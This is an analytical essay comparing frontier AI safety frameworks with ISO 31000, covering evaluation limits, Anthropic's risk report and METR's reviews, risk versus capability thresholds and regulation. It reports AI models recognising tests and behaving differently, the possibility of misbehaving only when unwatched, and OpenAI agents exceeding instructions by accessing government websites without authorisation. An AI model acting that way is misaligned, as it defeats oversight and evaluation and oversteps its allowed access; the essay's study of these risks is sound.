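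*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists what remains unsolved at each step. On identification, it notes that incident databases depend largely on voluntary reports, which favour events that attracted publicity. Companies pay more attention to what a model can do and tends to do than to who can use it and what they connect it to. Many safeguards are too new for anyone to know how often they fail, and many harms emerge only after other firms have built the model into their products.

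The paper names five open problems in risk identification. It classifies three as a mismatch between frontier AI and established risk management, one as a lack of scientific consensus, and one as a failure to apply what people already know. This classification is a judgement, but if it is roughly right, following ISO 31000 more closely would solve only a small part of the problem.

The limits of testing weaken risk analysis. Ziosi and colleagues note that a test can understate a model's abilities if the testers give it fewer attempts, less computing power or worse tools than later users will. Small changes in a question's wording can also change the result. Most tests examine one model alone, although models increasingly interact with each other. More careful testing should reduce these familiar kinds of measurement error.

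Unlike a steel wall under inspection, an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, discusses Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, readings of its internal states indicated that it took the situation for a test and that this shaped a choice it made. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%.

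cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes what the model does. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of all tests, but never in the 43% where it acts on the belief that it is in a test. It then misbehaves in 1% ÷ 0.57, or about 1.8%, of the others, which would be the better guess for real use. That is a modest correction. But if a model misbehaved only when it was confident that nobody was watching, the measured rate would be zero and so would the corrected one.

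### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 report is a good test of how far a company can get because it contains an assessment, not only a promise to do one. For misalignment, Anthropic describes pathways to catastrophe and supports its overall rating with eight main claims. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. The rating rose from "very low" in the previous report to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary.

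ISO 31000 allows risks to be analyzed in words, but the result can depend heavily on what the words mean. Suppose a company judges it "very unlikely" that a model is misaligned and "somewhat likely" that the safeguards would hold if it were. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that the model is misaligned and the safeguards would fail is 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%. If "very unlikely" means 0.1%, the chance is 0.04%, which is fifty times smaller.

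Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could examine the reasoning but had no separate evidence to check it against.

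Anthropic's own list of its assessment's limitations includes the possibilities that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that they recognise tests more often than it believes. Either could hide a high risk, and a finding of low risk is weak evidence if the same methods would probably have produced it when the risk was high. Suppose Anthropic's methods would give the answer "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. Someone who began at even odds should then be only 54% confident, after reading the report, that the risk is low. Anthropic will also have to argue again for the first of the eight claims, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, with each stronger model.

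*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* has a different measurement problem in its section on AI that automates AI research. It states that the company's best task-based tests have saturated, meaning models score so close to the maximum that the tests no longer show further improvement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

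The same commentary describes a control that failed unnoticed. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier's coverage and raised its earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result. The classifier is a program that screens for dangerous content, and a bow-tie diagram drawn during those months would have included it as a working control.

The weight METR's reviews deserve depends partly on METR's access and independence. Ziosi and colleagues observe in *Open Problems* that in many supposedly external audits, the developer chooses and pays the assessor and may be able to veto publication. Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. The November review of automated research had better terms. METR saw extensive non-public data, and although Anthropic could redact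 the published text, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

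## Deciding how much risk is acceptable and what to do about it

Suppose a company manages to estimate that its new model adds a 1 in 5,000 chance of a pandemic each year. ISO 31000 doesn't settle whether the company should release the model, because it lets each organisation choose its own risk criteria and sets no common limit. That is understandable in a standard meant for bakeries as well as chemical plants, but regulators of dangerous industries usually set limits.

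### Limits in other industries

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews the limits that regulators use in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries. The table shows some of these limits, plus the US guideline figure for reactor core damage.

| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
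| US nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

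*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts the aviation limit into one failure per 114,155 years of flying by a single aircraft. The US nuclear limit is much looser, but it applies to core damage, which need not harm the public because a containment building can hold most of the radioactive material. That limit is therefore a poor precedent for tolerating a 1 in 10,000 chance of mass death.

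An AI company could copy a risk limit from another industry, but these limits vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Swiss rules set an acceptable level 100,000 times stricter than British rules do. *Responsible Scaling*, a critique of Anthropic's original policy by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found maximum tolerances from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year for events that kill at least 1,000 people. IAPS thought Anthropic's thresholds probably allowed more risk than even the highest of these.

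A limit also needs a unit. Aviation limits are set per flight hour and nuclear limits per reactor-year, but an AI limit could apply to a model, a company or the whole industry. If ten companies each reached a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year, the public would face a total risk of about 1 in 100. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US rocket launches, for which regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, about the sum of the three. A company that divides its risks into more categories therefore needs a stricter limit for each to keep the total the same.

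### Capability thresholds and the case against them

Frontier safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a company commits to further safeguards. Risk thresholds, like those in the table, by contrast limit the likelihood of a given harm. In 2023 Simeon Campos of SaferAI, who later co-wrote the 2025 paper, compared Responsible Scaling Policies with ISO 31000 clause by clause.

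| Part of the policy | ISO 31000 counterpart | What Campos found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Limits: abilities that would make further scaling unsafe | Risk criteria | Any likelihood of harm |
| Evaluations and protections | Risk analysis and risk evaluation | A systematic search for risks, and an estimate of their level |
| Response: pausing until protections improve | Risk treatment | A level that the residual risk must fall below |
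| Accountability | Monitoring, review and reporting | Fairly little, apart from telling the people at risk before release |

Campos's main argument is that a capability threshold without a likelihood cannot show that a risk is acceptable. One example is a threshold that a model crosses when it would enable most people with a life sciences degree to make a biological weapon. Campos asked whether it would be fine if only 10% of them could. Among a million graduates, that would still be 100,000 people. Whether that risk is tolerable depends on how many of them would try and what would stop them, and the threshold doesn't include either.

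OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a good test of this argument. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The threshold worked in that crossing it led OpenAI to strengthen its protections, and OpenAI then released the model. But an outsider who knows that a model is "Critical" and has strong protections still doesn't know whether the annual chance of a disastrous attack is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

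Campos conceded that the ISO standards are weak. According to Campos, most people working on European AI standards agreed, and risk managers in fields such as medical devices thought the standards were extremely weak. The concession matters because ISO 31000 calls for risk criteria but does not require numbers, so a company could comply by offering "no model that helps a novice make a pathogen" as its criterion. Koessler and colleagues classify capability thresholds as one kind of risk acceptance criterion. The demand for a likelihood comes less from ISO 31000 than from industries like nuclear power.

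Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defended the policies in 2023. He argued that a good policy is a workable form of pause in which the company stops at a stated point and resumes when it has met stated conditions, which is easier to agree on than an open-ended halt. Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre where the idea took shape, also defended them. He thought that good policies could greatly reduce risk but were no substitute for regulation. These replies better support the claim that a company is more likely to act on a test result than on a disputed probability. Neither shows that the risk below a threshold is acceptable.

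Koessler and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They agree that risk thresholds are better in principle, because such thresholds directly concern harm to society and let a company treat cyber and biological risks consistently. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to accept whatever level of risk it later estimates. But they consider current estimates too unreliable to determine release decisions, partly because of the lack of past incidents and partly because companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might attack. A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate.

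They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. If estimates improve, risk thresholds should count for more. Campos responded to the worry about bad estimates by arguing that nuclear engineers in the 1970s also had little data and got better at estimating by doing it. That seems right about reactors, but a reactor design stays much the same for decades, which gave the engineers time to improve.

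### Linking the two kinds of threshold

Campos and colleagues propose that a company translate its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, into thresholds for pairs of measurements. A key risk indicator measures something that raises the risk, usually a model's ability. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching one. If it can't, development stops until it can.

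In a fictional example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the company must protect it against theft at a specified security level. This requirement is meant to keep the chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1% a year.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with an invented case. Suppose that:

- criminals make 20 serious attempts a year to cause some disaster;
- in each attempt, there is a 5% chance that the model's help would be decisive, turning a failure into a success;
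- the safeguards fail to block that help 1% of the time.

The expected number of disasters is 20 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year, or one a century. If the limit is 0.001 a year, the safeguards can fail at most 0.1% of the time, because 20 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.001. The risk indicator's value is therefore a 5% chance of decisive help, and the control indicator's matching value is a 0.1% failure rate.

Any two of the three quantities (limit, ability and safeguards) determine the third. Campos and colleagues think companies have few safeguards to choose from for the worst risks, so in practice they can mainly vary the model's ability. If the company in the example can't get its failure rate below 1%, it can meet the limit only with a model whose help would be decisive 0.5% of the time instead of 5%. If the number of attempts doubled to 40, the risk would double with no change to the model, which is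 why Campos and colleagues want companies to track outside indicators such as criminals' use of AI.

The method's weakness is that its inputs are uncertain. Suppose the number of attempts could be anywhere from 5 to 80 a year, the chance of decisive help from 1% to 25%, and the failure rate from 0.2% to 5%. The lowest values give 5 × 0.01 × 0.002 = 0.0001 disasters a year, and the highest give 80 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 1. The estimate therefore ranges from one disaster in 10,000 years to one every year, so the company could be far below its limit or a thousand times over it.

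Using the best guess for each input can understate the risk. Suppose the company is 90% sure that its safeguards fail 0.1% of the time, but thinks there is a 10% chance that someone finds a general way round them and they fail 5% of the time. The average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059, so the expected number of disasters is 0.0059 a year. That is almost six times the limit the company set, even though its best guess meets that limit.

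Testing can narrow some of the ranges. To be 95% confident that safeguards fail less than 0.1% of the time, a company would need about 3,000 independent attacks, all of which fail. That is feasible if the test attacks resemble real ones, but real attackers learn from each other and look for methods the testers missed. Campos and colleagues accept that it is still hard to quantify how abilities translate into risks. Even so, making the estimates helps show which input matters most, and critics can dispute an estimate more easily when it is stated as a number.

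### The charge of unreasonable confidence

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) makes a harsher criticism. It reviews frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and finds that none gives an acceptable level of residual risk or a process for estimating residual risk. The paper is part of a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, though the series does not speak for the whole institute.

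They want companies to estimate how likely they are to fail to anticipate a dangerous ability, to detect it, and to contain it. They argue that the frameworks instead treat a model as safe once the company has assessed it as safe. For example, Meta's framework refers to thresholds that trigger safeguards, but the actual trigger is a test result suggesting that the model may have reached a threshold. If the test misses the ability, the safeguards are not triggered.

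Collman and colleagues also object to counting only listed dangers in the total. In the hypothetical case above, if routes to disaster that nobody has thought of add another 0.002 a year, the total exceeds the limit of 0.001 even with perfect safeguards on the known route. They cite Anthropic's decision to leave highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand it well enough. They argue that a poorly understood risk should still be estimated, but with a wide range.

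Collman and colleagues accept that a number for unknown dangers would be a guess, but they want companies to publish one anyway, as NASA publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure. This seems right, provided that nobody mistakes the guess for a measurement. They also claim that an honest estimate would show that continued scaling is reckless. That claim needs more support, because it depends on their view that extinction is likely, and a company's failure to publish a number is not evidence of what the number would be.

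### Treating a risk nobody may survive

Once a risk exceeds the limit, the organisation chooses among the treatments described earlier, from avoiding the risk to retaining it. Some of these only make sense if somebody is left to bear the loss. Insurance, for example, would be useless after an extinction because there would be no insurer and no claimant. Even when people survive, insurance may cover very little of the loss. If a pandemic killed a million people and courts valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion, and a $1 billion policy would cover 0.01% of them.

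Retaining a risk has a similar problem. A firm with hundreds of tanks can retain the risk of leaks because its losses in most years will be close to the average. Humanity cannot average the losses from an irreversible catastrophe over many tries. A 1% chance each year becomes a 39% chance over 50 years (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and even 0.1% a year becomes about 5%.

ISO 31000 also relies on monitoring and review, so that an organisation improves as it learns. Stelling and colleagues point out that some AI harms could be irreversible, which would leave little opportunity for this. Organisations can still learn from smaller failures, but only if these happen before a large one and somebody notices them. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation.

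The remaining treatments reduce the chance or the size of the harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes several layers: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and safeguards that block misuse after release. ISO 31000 also lists taking or increasing a risk to pursue an opportunity. This is ordinary business when a firm risks its own money, but an AI company that released a more dangerous model for its benefits would mostly be risking other people's lives.

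Benefits should carry some weight in setting a risk limit. Koessler and colleagues allow that larger benefits can justify a looser limit, but explain that the two are difficult to weigh. Maritime regulators have used company revenue as a measure of benefit, but revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery. Collman and colleagues note that Anthropic has defended its work partly by arguing that its research improves the world's understanding of AI risk, but they knew of no published estimate comparing that benefit with the risk the company adds.

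#### OpenAI avoids a risk

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

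This is avoidance in the ISO sense, and it is evidence that companies sometimes give up a release for safety's sake. The avoidance was partial, though. Someone could still steal the model or staff could misuse it, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also set the "bar" itself, and Jain's statement did not express it as a likelihood of harm.

The same day, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases, or evidence-based arguments about risk, as a goal. It says they are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

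#### Anthropic changes its criteria

Anthropic once committed in its policy to pause development if a model needed stronger safeguards that the company could not put in place. In an early version, it also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. Collman and colleagues criticised Anthropic for removing that promise from a later version. In February 2026, the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

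ISO 31000 allows such a change. In the tank example, the equivalent would be raising the $50,000 limit because the repair was expensive, which would leave the wall as thin as before.

A serious argument for the change is that a careful company's pause could raise the total risk. Suppose the careful company adds an expected 0.001 disasters a year and a careless rival adds 0.003. If the careful company pauses and its customers move to the rival, raising the rival's figure to 0.005, the total rises from 0.004 to 0.005. Whether a real pause would raise the total depends on how many customers would move, how much worse the rival's safeguards are, and whether the pause would persuade others to stop.

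In 2023, Campos objected to clauses that let a company continue on the grounds that its rivals were worse, because every company thinks of itself as one of the safer ones. Koessler and colleagues describe the same problem, in which each company may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A commitment that binds all of them would avoid this, but no company can make one alone.

OpenAI has also revised its rules under pressure. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework after Astra came close to the critical cyber threshold. A rewrite can tighten rules as well as loosen them, and new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. But a company that revises a threshold just as a model approaches it should explain what it has learned about the danger since it set the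 old one.

### Who may accept a risk for other people

Since the residual risk falls mostly on people who have not agreed to it, Koessler et al. and Campos et al. both conclude that regulators should ultimately set the limits, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. Until then, Campos et al. want companies to publish their limits, consult the public, and justify any large departure from other industries' norms.

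Recent laws make parts of the process compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. ISO 31000 has no such rule. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 adds annual independent audits from 2028, so developers will no longer be the only ones assessing their compliance.

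The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories agree to define risk tiers in advance, allow a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This is stricter than ISO 31000, which lets an organisation go ahead even if it has no adequate treatment for a risk.

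None of the three sets a maximum acceptable likelihood of catastrophe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both the Californian law and the EU code, shows how much they leave to the company. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, and sorts models into tiers by capability. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model if its residual risk is above acceptable levels, and to record why it accepts a risk and what could undermine that reasoning. It has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. But the framework gives no probability at which a risk becomes unacceptable, and OpenAI uses "a holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

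Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks creates more legal risk for those that make specific promises, unless the law requires a numerical limit. A regulator can more easily enforce a promise to keep the chance of a disaster below 1 in 1,000 a year than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards.
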